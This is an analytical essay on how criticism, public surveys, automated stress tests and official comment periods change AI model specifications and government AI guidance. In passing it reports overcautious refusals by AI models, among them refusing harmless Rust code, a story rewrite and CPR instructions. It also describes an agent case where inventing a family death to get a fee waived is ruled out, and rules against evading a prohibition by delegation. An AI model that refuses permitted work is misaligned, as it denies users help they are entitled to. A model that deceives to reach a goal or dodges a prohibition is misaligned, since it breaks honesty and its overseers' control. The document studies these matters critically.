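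OpenAI tightened other rules for agents in the same version. The model must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task or acting indirectly. A new section, which Mowshowitz welcomed, requires the model to support human attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down, and to report signs that something has gone wrong with its goals.

An agent must also still stay within its scope. In another example that Clubic describes, a user tells the model to use any means to get an airline to cancel a $150 change fee. The airline turns out to make exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but the model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

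### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Its emphasis on character, which Mowshowitz likes, makes it harder to see whether criticism has changed the text. Someone who dislikes OpenAI's side-effects rule can ask the company to move it back up to root level, and anyone can see whether it does. A description of good character has no rank, so a critic usually has to ask for a different emphasis, and if the emphasis later shifts a little, it is hard to tell why.

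Outside experts and earlier Claude models commented on the constitution before Anthropic published it. Reviewers have an advantage at that stage because the drafters have not yet defended the text in public or trained a finished model on it. But Anthropic chose the reviewers, and outsiders can't compare the comments with the drafts to see which comments led to edits, so any resulting changes are at best claimed rather than verified.

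The Claude models were unusual reviewers. A model can apply a draft to thousands of invented cases in an afternoon, which few human experts would have the patience to do, and the cases where its answers vary often point to underspecified passages. Its opinion on whether the values are the right ones is worth less. Anthropic had already trained it on earlier statements of similar values, so its approval of the draft may show only that the training worked.

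Since publication, critics at Oxford have objected that Claude's constitution omits international human rights. The omission matters partly because a company can change a list of values it wrote itself. Human rights treaties and court decisions would give outsiders a standard that Anthropic doesn't control. People in countries with little influence over an American company could also appeal to treaties that their own governments may have signed.

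Anthropic could reply that human rights law was written mainly for states and its broad principles often conflict in the cases a chatbot handles. For example, the rights to privacy and free expression both bear on a request to write about a neighbour, and naming them doesn't settle what Claude should write. This is a fair point about everyday requests, but it is less convincing for requests to help with torture or the persecution of a minority, where international law is fairly clear and the request might come from a government.

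The October 2025 version of OpenAI's text calls human rights "paramount" to the company's mission, and its list of severe harms uses terms with established meanings in international law, such as genocide and torture. However, these commitments are in the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers and does not intend as direct instructions to the model. Adding similar language to Claude's constitution would formally meet the Oxford objection, but its effect on Claude's behaviour would depend on where Anthropic put it and how it trained Claude on it. If a later edition added international human rights, the change could be traced to the objection, though other people may well have asked for the same thing.

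Anthropic makes the final decision on the constitution, as OpenAI does on the Model Spec. OpenAI makes changes easier for critics to track by publishing dated versions and a changelog. Mowshowitz could therefore compare the October 2026 text with the previous version and report within a week that the side-effects rule had moved. Nobody outside Anthropic can similarly check whether the comments its experts and models made on drafts of the constitution changed the text.

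## What do surveys and automated tests find that readers miss?

Surveys and automated tests can find disagreements that appear only when someone applies a rule to a particular request. Two readers can approve of a rule about political content and never discover that only one of them thinks it allows a speech for a named candidate. Anthropic and OpenAI have both surveyed the public about how their models should behave, and researchers have used AI models to search the companies' rules for faults.

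### Writing a constitution by vote

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked members of the public to write principles for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial run that included them had problems with its data.

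Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced repeats. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant suggestions. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because a new principle would not give the model a way to report it.

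The researchers then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 95% of A and 70% of B support a statement, it has about 87% support overall but scores only 0.67. If 86% of each group supports a second statement, it has slightly less support overall but scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have been included. This scoring protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also drops principles on which the groups really differ.

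The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length so that the training method would work as before. They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, has a model criticise and revise its own answers using such principles. The model also uses them to choose between pairs of answers, and further training rewards it for giving answers like the ones it chose. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, with the same data, settings and random seeds.

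About half the ideas appeared in both constitutions. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and raters found almost no difference in helpfulness. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard stereotype test. The standard model did slightly better on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

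The public's emphasis on objectivity had effects that few readers would have predicted. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the public model seems to have declined more often to give political opinions. Both behaviors make sense for a model trained to be impartial and respect evidence, but someone reading "as unbiased and objective as possible" might have expected it to become more talkative or more cautious overall.

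When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to its own rules, based on this research.

The researchers did not measure how closely either model followed each principle. In *C3AI* (2025), Yara Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet investigated this for any model trained with Constitutional AI. Participants also voted on each statement separately. They could vote for a helpful chatbot and for a cautious one, but not on which should take priority when helpfulness and caution conflict. The researchers left that to the model and acknowledged that such trade-offs need much more human input.

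### Ranking answers

For its collective alignment study of August 2025, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. It did not ask them to read or write any rules. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI picked because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. One prompt in the published data asks for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini. Participants saw four answers to each prompt. OpenAI generated three to represent different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking, scored criteria for a good answer, and wrote criteria of their own.

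OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before answering, and had it rank the same answers by the spec's rules. When OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as this "Model Spec Ranker", the model's rankings agreed with participants' rankings about 80% of the time on average.

If "agreement" means putting a pair of answers in the same order, random rankings would agree half the time. Four answers make six pairs, so 80% agreement would mean that the ranker and the participant differed on about one pair per prompt. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

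The 80% figure may overstate how well the text matches people's views. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranker on human preference data, which probably affected how the ranker interpreted the rules. Testing the same model without the rules would show how often its rankings match participants' anyway. If they matched 75% of the time, the Model Spec would account for little of the agreement.

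### How rankings became edits

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed edits. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and suggested new wording. The ranker re-ranked the answers using that wording, and OpenAI kept the suggestions that increased agreement with participants. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted edits, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address each edit.

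The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read the hundreds of thousands of rankings that a larger survey would produce. The automated method can process that many, although it selects wording that works for one particular ranker, and a different model might interpret the same wording differently.

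OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals and separated clarifications, where participants agreed with the intent behind the Model Spec, from changes of principle, where participants disagreed with it. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority levels.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, reproduces one of the edits OpenAI adopted. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them. The new wording keeps that condition but allows content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", and adds that it does not matter which politician, party or campaign the content concerns.

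Suppose a user wants a speech for a rally supporting the town mayor's re-election. Under the old rule, one reader might forbid the speech because it supports a particular candidate and so isn't "general", while another might allow it because they think "general" describes the audience. The new wording allows the speech but would still forbid a letter designed to play on one pensioner's fears. A careful reader could have found the ambiguity in the old rule without a survey, but it is easy to miss because each reader tends to settle on one meaning without noticing the other.

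OpenAI did not adopt two of the more ambitious proposals, according to OwnYourAI. Many participants wanted the model to write more political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because this could help someone target individual voters on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its earlier intentions but postponed it because the safeguards needed more research and product work.

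OpenAI has a reasonable argument for not simply following the rankings. Someone who ranks one tailored letter cannot see what a million such letters would do to an election. Participants also judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or the risk of users becoming emotionally dependent on the model. Still, the edit OpenAI adopted clarified an existing permission, and OpenAI refused or postponed the two proposals that would have allowed substantially more. On this evidence, the survey influenced the wording of the rules more than their principles.

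The most important limit OpenAI admits is that participants never checked the final proposals. Someone may rank the mayor's speech first because it is well written, and a researcher may take this as support for campaign speeches. Participants' written explanations make such mistakes less likely but cannot rule them out. OpenAI recognised that the only way to be sure was to show some participants the old and new wording and ask which one matched what they meant.

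The company also worried that people might not accept rules produced by a largely automated process they found hard to understand. But it published the survey data, so outsiders can look for patterns it missed or argue that the same rankings support a different rule.

### Searching for rules that conflict

Neither survey asked people to decide which of two conflicting rules should prevail. Courts often settle such conflicts one case at a time. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges and notes that a rule's meaning becomes clearer as judges apply it to varied cases. Automated tests can supply hundreds of thousands of cases, although most are artificial.

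Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, began with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in real conversations with Claude. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that forced a choice between the two values. In one request, a user who is presenting to the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. For each pair, the AI models also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. The researchers ended up with more than 410,000 scenarios.

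Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. Another AI model scored each answer on both values, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores, which is larger when the scores are more spread out, and used whichever value divided the models more:

D = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2)

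More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the twelve models. The researchers counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more in the models' scores on a value as high disagreement. For example, if two of five models score 6 and the other three score 1, the standard deviation is about 2.4.

The researchers tested OpenAI's five models against the April 2025 Model Spec to find out whether the disagreements were related to the rules. They chose this spec because it was the only detailed one a company had published. Three AI judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the full text and voted on whether each answer complied. Answers the judges found ambiguous counted as failures.

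| Result for OpenAI's five models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among the five |
|---|---|---|
| All complied | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some complied and some did not | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| None complied | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues focus on scenarios where none of the models complied with the rules. If five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them. It was nearly five times as common for every model to break the rules when the models disagreed with one another, and this happened in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement. The researchers examined examples and found rules that contradicted each other or that reasonable readers could interpret in several ways.

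One recurring conflict was between the rule to assume users have good intentions and the rules against causing harm. Suppose a user asks for information that is useful in research but could be dangerous, and the Model Spec does not list that danger. The model might break a safety rule by answering, or treat an honest researcher as malicious by refusing.

In 77% of the high-disagreement scenarios, some models complied and others did not. The judges therefore thought that at least one of OpenAI's models had given an acceptable answer in each of these scenarios. The simplest explanation is that training had not taught all five models to follow the same rule. Disagreement is a good way to find scenarios worth examining, but it does not by itself show that the specification's text is at fault.

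The percentages also do not measure how often ChatGPT breaks its rules in ordinary use. The researchers designed even the "random" scenarios to force difficult choices, and few people make requests like these every day.

### One request and two rules

Zhang and colleagues describe a user who wanted to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis so that friends on social media could relate to it. An OpenAI model declined and suggested sharing the story as it was.

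The judges disagreed about whether this followed the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it compliant because the Model Spec lets a model "politely push back" against a request that conflicts with the user's best interests. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it non-compliant because another rule lets the model transform text a user provides, even if the subject is sensitive.

Suppose OpenAI asked five of its models to rewrite the account, and three did while two refused. If the rule about transforming text clearly applies, the three were right and OpenAI should retrain the other two. But if the rule about pushing back applies equally well, all five followed the Model Spec, and retraining would only hide the conflict between the rules. OpenAI would have to decide which rule prevails, perhaps by saying that a model may raise a concern once but should then do as the user asks.

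The judges' disagreement is better evidence about the text than the answering models' disagreement would be, because each judge could consult the full Model Spec while the answering models relied on their training. But a judge can also make a mistake, and the text may already be clear enough. Claude seems to have the better argument here, since pushing back politely is different from refusing, and it is hard to see how the rewrite would harm the user.

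OpenAI could investigate by rewriting the rule and rerunning the test. If the judges now agreed, the old wording had probably caused their disagreement. If the judges agreed but the answering models still differed after training on the new wording, the training would be the more likely cause.

Other disagreements in the same study have simpler explanations. A user asked for code using "unsafe" types, which are a normal part of the Rust programming language. Some larger models refused, while smaller ones recognised the request as harmless. The larger models had apparently learned to be wary of the word, so no rule needed changing. In another case, Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology because Anthropic had added a separate filter for biological risks.

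Sometimes the models gave different answers and the judges accepted them all. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build self-defence tools, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. Zhang and colleagues think the Model Spec should distinguish better answers from merely acceptable ones. That would help in this case, but a text that identified the best answer to every request would be far too long, and some variation between acceptable answers does no harm.

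A search for disagreement between models can also miss faults that all the models share. For example, every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers considered this a violation, because the Model Spec told models to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

The results also depend heavily on the judges. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1%, while the other two judges objected to about 36%. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, all five models would have failed in 49.4% of the most divisive scenarios, compared with 9.7% under majority voting. Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings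 of the rules. They consider the disagreements useful because each one points to a passage that might need a clearer definition or another example.

### Testing models against their developers' own rules

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a company's model follows the company's published rules, using another copy of the model as the judge. They call this three-way consistency. A company would find it hard to dismiss a poor result as a rival's misreading. A good result is less informative, because a model that misunderstands a rule may make the same mistake when it judges the answer.

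Researchers divided three documents into 118 statements: 46 from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each statement, and the researchers selected 20 for each, for a total of 2,360. They checked a small random sample by hand, then tested 16 models from six companies.

Anthropic's models complied with their own company's rules 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9%, and Google's 64%. Each company had set itself different rules, so these figures do not show that Claude is better behaved than Gemini. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper about Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, and may not represent what Google wanted from Gemini. The researchers also selected prompts to produce both good and bad answers, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations.

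The most useful result for anyone editing the rules concerns OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm, on which most models scored badly. When Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations, they found that models had lost marks largely for trying to help people in danger, rather than for ignoring them. In one example, models failed because they explained how to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the emergency treatment for someone whose heart has stopped.

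The rule first required the model to try to prevent imminent harm. It then required the model to avoid advice that could cause physical harm if wrong, to say that it lacked training, and to offer only generic advice without explaining what the advice was for. CPR instructions could save a person's life, but they arguably break every part of the rule except the first.

Ahmed and colleagues blame both the rule's narrow wording and the judges, who applied that wording and ignored the rule's purpose. If a developer used such judgments as rewards in training, the model might learn to withhold instructions that someone urgently needed, whichever was at fault. A short exception for standard first aid would probably fix the rule. A reviewer might well have approved the text, because the caution sounds sensible until one thinks of an actual emergency.

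The rule on refusals caused no such trouble. It called for a brief apology and statement that the model can't help, without preaching. GPT models did well on it, while Claude models often wrote long refusals with remarks that a user could find judgmental. Claude's low scores seem to reflect a real difference in how the companies train their models. They do not show that short refusals are better, because a model can get full marks on this kind of test by perfectly following a bad rule.

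### OpenAI's tests and later edits

OpenAI's own Model Spec Evals, published in March 2026, are designed to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible with a small number of scenarios. They check both whether models comply and whether they interpret the text as OpenAI intended. OpenAI has an advantage over outside testers in checking interpretation, because it can ask the people who wrote a rule what they meant. It reported broad improvement in newer models but acknowledged that a small part of this came from judging older models by rules it wrote after training them.

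There is some evidence that testing has changed the Model Spec. OpenAI says its reasons for updating the document include ambiguities that staff find during testing, when different reasonable interpretations of the text lead to different behaviour. But it does not link particular edits to particular tests.

The outside studies' influence is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues tested the April 2025 version, but OpenAI had already revised it by the time their paper appeared that October. In October 2026 OpenAI added clearer guidance on trade-offs between goals, broadly as Zhang and colleagues had asked. By then OpenAI had its own tests, and many other critics had raised the same general problem. The CPR case could provide much clearer evidence, because an exception for first-aid instructions would directly address a specific fault Ahmed and colleagues had described in public.

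## What do official comment periods change, and who is heard?

OpenAI used its survey to look for disagreement, whereas an official comment period relies on people to write in. Government texts opened for comment usually specify what developers must or should do, so they shape AI systems indirectly. For example, a rule that a company must test whether its model helps with cyberattacks doesn't change the model, but the company may add a safeguard if it dislikes the result.

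### NIST's guidance on misuse

In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, published the first draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024). The guidance covers large general-purpose models that could endanger public safety if someone deliberately misused them, for example to develop a biological weapon. Its seven objectives run from anticipating misuse before development to publishing reports about it. The comment period lasted 45 days, until 9 September, and a second draft followed in January 2025.

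Several commenters objected to how the draft treated open-weight models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. Mozilla (2024) wrote that the recommendations assumed a developer who controls the model centrally, and that they disproportionately burdened everyone except a few very large companies. A research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center (2024) complained that open-source AI seemed to be an afterthought.

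Others asked for particular wording. The think tank TechFreedom, in *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*, asked NIST to say which practices apply to open models and which to closed ones, and to weigh benefits and marginal risk. Stanford HAI, in *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024), asked for an explicit statement that practices such as monitoring an API should not discourage open release unless there is evidence of marginal risk.

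Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. Suppose 20 of every 100 fraud attempts succeed with existing tools, and 22 would succeed with a new model's help. The marginal risk is two extra successes per 100 attempts. This measure helps developers of open models whenever the dangerous information is already in libraries or in another developer's model.

The July draft already told developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with the alternatives, including other AI models, but it did not name this idea. The January draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), named it and moved it into the statement of scope, so the whole document applies to the risk a model adds.

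The problem with this is that the existing tools include earlier models. If the success rate starts at 20 per hundred and ten models in a row each add two, no single release looks dangerous, but the rate doubles to 40. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2024, would reveal the increase, but the January draft doesn't set one.

Other changes are easiest to see side by side.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
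|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Define a risk threshold for each expected kind of misuse | Match expected capabilities to safeguards, bearing in mind the organisation's risk tolerance |
| Release | Release only if misuse risk is adequately managed; otherwise modify, delay or cancel | If risk can't be adequately managed, decide whether to modify or delay |
| Open weights | Consider when it is appropriate to make weights widely available | Consider offering the model through an API before releasing weights |
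| Theft | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorised access "(if necessary)" |
| Last resort | Perhaps don't develop the model at all | Perhaps delay developing it |

The advocates of open models got part of what they wanted. The January text says that practices may vary with a developer's size and resources, which addresses Mozilla's point about burden. It also suggests that after releasing weights, a developer can still keep a channel for reports of misuse and work with the sites that host altered copies. But it doesn't list the practices that apply to open models, and its main text lacks the statement Stanford asked for. Both drafts warn that a developer can do very little to undo a release of weights.

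The changes to thresholds and cancellation probably matter more for safety. A developer following the July draft might have written in advance, "We will not release a model that lets an amateur carry out a fraud that now takes a professional." Anyone who saw that sentence could later compare it with the test results. A developer following the January draft would write something like, "If the model can help with this fraud, we will add a filter and watch for misuse."

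There is a reasonable case for the new approach. Testers can measure whether a model can do something much more easily than they can estimate how much harm will follow, and NIST acknowledged in the July draft that the relationship between the two is often unclear. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, had called the draft's model of risk assessment overly restrictive. But developers can't tell from a list of safeguards when those safeguards are no longer enough. NIST weakened the commitment to stop but didn't remove it. In the January draft, it still asks developers to record why they judged a release to be within their risk tolerance, and to halt development if they can't protect a model that has to stay secret.

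None of this, including the removal of the word "canceled" from the advice on release, appears among the five "key updates" in NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Those updates are a clearer treatment of marginal risk, attention to open models, advice for other companies in the supply chain, and new appendices on testing and on biological, chemical and cyber risks.

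### Who caused the changes?

NIST said the second draft incorporated feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. It did not say which comment led to which change, so the feedback's effect on the draft is NIST's own claim. A disposition of comments would have clarified many of these links, especially for the thresholds.

The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), from the safety-focused Center for AI Policy, welcomed several changes that matched the center's earlier feedback, including more detail about timing over a model's life. Both organisations could be right, since the draft grew a great deal and had room for requests from both sides. Neither statement shows that NIST would have written something different without that organisation's comments.

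There are also other explanations for two of the biggest changes. On 30 July 2024, four days after the comment period opened, another agency in NIST's department published a report on open-weight models. Stanford and TechFreedom both pointed NIST to that agency's work, but NIST's staff would very likely have seen it anyway. In October, a presidential memorandum on national security required the institute to issue guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities. The long appendices on biological and cyber risks may owe more to that order than to any comment.

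One small edit shows how hard it is to match requests with results. SIIA, a software trade association, asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where nobody yet knew how to carry them out. The July draft had defined every objective as "an aspirational outcome", and the January draft changed this to "a target outcome". But NIST also added a footnote acknowledging that the science may not yet allow developers to achieve some objectives fully, and that the practices may then only help them get closer. SIIA got roughly the meaning it wanted without the word, so a search for matching phrases would have counted its request as a failure.

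Comments can also help to keep a passage in place. Researchers at Princeton CITP (2024), a university centre for technology policy, praised the July draft's emphasis on access for researchers. The January draft kept the recommendation that companies promise not to sue outside researchers who test models in good faith, but comparing the two drafts cannot show whether it was ever at risk of removal or whether comments helped to keep it.

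NIST took comments on the second draft until March 2025 but does not seem to have published a final version. By then the new administration had rescinded the executive order under which NIST had begun the work, and the AI Safety Institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026, NIST was listing newer work, including AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after release. Developers can still follow the January draft, because the guidance was always voluntary, but the changes that commenters won are in a document that may never be finished.

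### The European code of practice

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI has more force because companies that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting the legal duties the EU's AI Act imposes on developers, at least until the delayed European technical standards are ready. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The European Commission counted almost 1,000 participants at the opening meeting in September 2024, including AI developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics. It had already received about 430 submissions in a consultation. Drafts came out in November, December and March, and the final text on 10 July 2025.

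The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, and the argument over it was largely about which risks a company must assess. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; the use of models to automate AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, only four were compulsory. The chairs had made automated AI research part of loss of control, so it stayed compulsory, but they had moved discrimination to a second list of risks that companies could consider.

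Civil society groups objected that assessing threats to fundamental rights had become optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act made the same objection in a letter to the Commission that March. The final text keeps the four compulsory risks, but it also requires companies to follow a structured process to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, with discrimination listed as one example.

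Within four months, this partly reversed the change the critics had attacked, so the effect is traceable. A company must still fully assess discrimination only if it concludes from its own search that the risk is systemic, whereas it must always assess whether its model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The cause is also uncertain because of the letter from Parliament. The chairs had good reason to listen to the people who wrote the law, regardless of what the other participants said.

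The first draft set out the principle of outside evaluation but left much of the detail open. The third draft required companies to get independent assessments before releasing a model, unless the model was similar to one already shown to be safe or the company could not find a qualified assessor. The final text keeps similar exceptions. They are understandable, since few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but they give a company some room to decide that its new model resembles its old one.

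The final code's reporting rules ended up more exact than the AI Act, which says that developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase open to interpretation. The code sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as lasting damage to someone's health. Companies send full reports to the EU's AI Office but publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

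### California's account of its feedback

A much smaller exercise in California left a better record. After vetoing an AI safety bill in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on governing the most capable models. They released a draft in March 2025 with a feedback form and received over 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final version, has a section that summarises the criticisms by theme and lists the changes to each chapter.

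The fullest example concerns the thresholds that decide which developers a law covers. Legislators often base these on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. According to Bommasani and colleagues, some commenters thought compute thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to reject them more firmly, and everyone who raised the subject admitted that they have serious flaws. The final report strengthened its criticism of relying on compute alone and says compute may work best as an inexpensive first filter for identifying developers who deserve a closer look.

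The report moved partway towards the sceptics' position. Readers can see that both sides submitted comments, while NIST's announcement includes less information about the argument over open models.

Other requests led to smaller changes. Commenters noted that the draft had no precise definitions for its proposed system for reporting harmful events. The revised chapter puts more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, so that officials don't get more reports than they can handle, but leaves policymakers to write it. Commenters also wanted more on protecting whistleblowers, and the revision mentions people who are not employees. Some argued that AI companies had been far more cooperative than the tobacco and fossil fuel companies in the report's case studies. The final version still draws on both industries, but includes more on incentives for good behaviour.

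This falls short of a full disposition of comments. The summary names no commenters, because they had been promised privacy on the form. The working group gave few reasons for refusing changes, beyond having "different views" on many of the critiques. It attributed the revisions jointly to further review, feedback and rapid change in the field, so a commenter can find the theme and the matching edit but can't be sure that the comments led to the edit. Still, the whole write-up takes only about four pages, so the usual excuse that such a record is too much work is not very convincing for a consultation of this size.

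There were also ways to be heard other than the feedback form. The report thanks 24 named reviewers of the draft, most of them at universities and none listed with an AI company. One was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit. He had also signed the centre's comments on the first NIST draft (Schuett, Williams and colleagues, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*). Governments naturally consult the same specialists when there are few of them, so agreement between two official documents may reflect one small circle of advisers and shouldn't count as two independent judgements.

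### Whose comments lead to changes?

Political scientists have studied this question for longer in ordinary US rulemaking, where the records are better. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined about 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and compared this with how each rule changed between the proposal and the final version. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not seem to do the same for other kinds of commenters.

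This is a correlation, and some of it has an innocent explanation. A company that has to install equipment knows what it costs and whether it works, and an agency should correct a mistake that the company points out. Businesses also sent more than half of the comments, so agencies heard their case more often. The general public never noticed most of the rules in the study, and the pattern might be weaker for rules that newspapers cover, as they did the AI Act.

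Comments may also come too late to matter much. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published its proposals, industry had over a hundred times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did. Officials may already have settled the main questions with the groups that contacted them early by the time a draft is open to everyone.

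The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2025) made a similar complaint about the EU code in *Coded for Privileged Access*. They objected that the large AI developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs. Most other participants joined big online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered. The groups argued that the workshops helped the companies weaken the text.

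The Commission had announced the workshops openly at the start. It explained that model developers are the main parties who have to follow the code, and it promised to share a record of the discussions with the other participants. Developers' duty to comply is a fair reason to consult them, since a testing rule is useless if nobody can carry out the test, but it's a weaker reason to give them separate workshops. People whom a model might discriminate against don't have to comply with the code, but they have as much at stake as developers in whether it covers discrimination.

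The drafts partly fit the complaint, because discrimination dropped off the compulsory list during the workshops. But developers did not get everything they wanted in the text. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The groups' evidence shows unequal access much more clearly than its effects. Establishing those effects would require comparing what the companies asked for in the workshops with each later draft.

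Groups without that kind of access sometimes try to influence the outcome by submitting many comments. This rarely suits the process, because an agency has to answer significant arguments rather than count votes, and a thousand copies of one letter contain only one argument. The copies can still show officials that many people care about an issue, or lead a politician to take it up, provided that the people are real.

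Public comments often do not come from the people they name. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. The New York Attorney General's office (2021) found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign paid for by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, many in the names of people who had never agreed to it. On the other side, one college student submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

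Officials could spot many of those because the wording repeated, but a language model can word each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 different comments on a proposal to change Idaho's health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He submitted them through the government's website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. Volunteers who tried to tell his comments from human ones did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the officials which comments were his so they could ignore them.

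The model he used was far weaker than today's models, which can also invent plausible technical objections and supporting facts. These are a worse problem for an agency than duplicate letters, because the agency must check each new argument before dismissing it. Consultations on AI are especially easy to distort this way. NIST heard from about 70 experts and California received about 60 submissions, so one person using a chatbot could double either total in an afternoon.

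## What can reviewers not judge in an unfinished specification?

Even expert reviewers cannot judge what the authors have not yet written. A draft with a gap could become many different finished texts, depending on how the authors fill it. An objection that holds for all of these texts defeats the design, but if it holds for only some, the authors can use it to work out what the missing part must rule out.

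Suppose a company publishes a draft rule for an AI agent that pays its bills: "The agent may pay an invoice without asking anyone if the amount is below the limit." The company has not yet chosen the limit. One reader objects that a fraudster could split a large false invoice into small ones. The fraudster could steal £10,000 with 20 invoices for £500 each if the limit is £1,000, or with 200 invoices for £50 each if it is £100. A lower limit makes the fraud more tedious but doesn't stop it, so the company needs a different rule, perhaps one that also caps the agent's total weekly payments.

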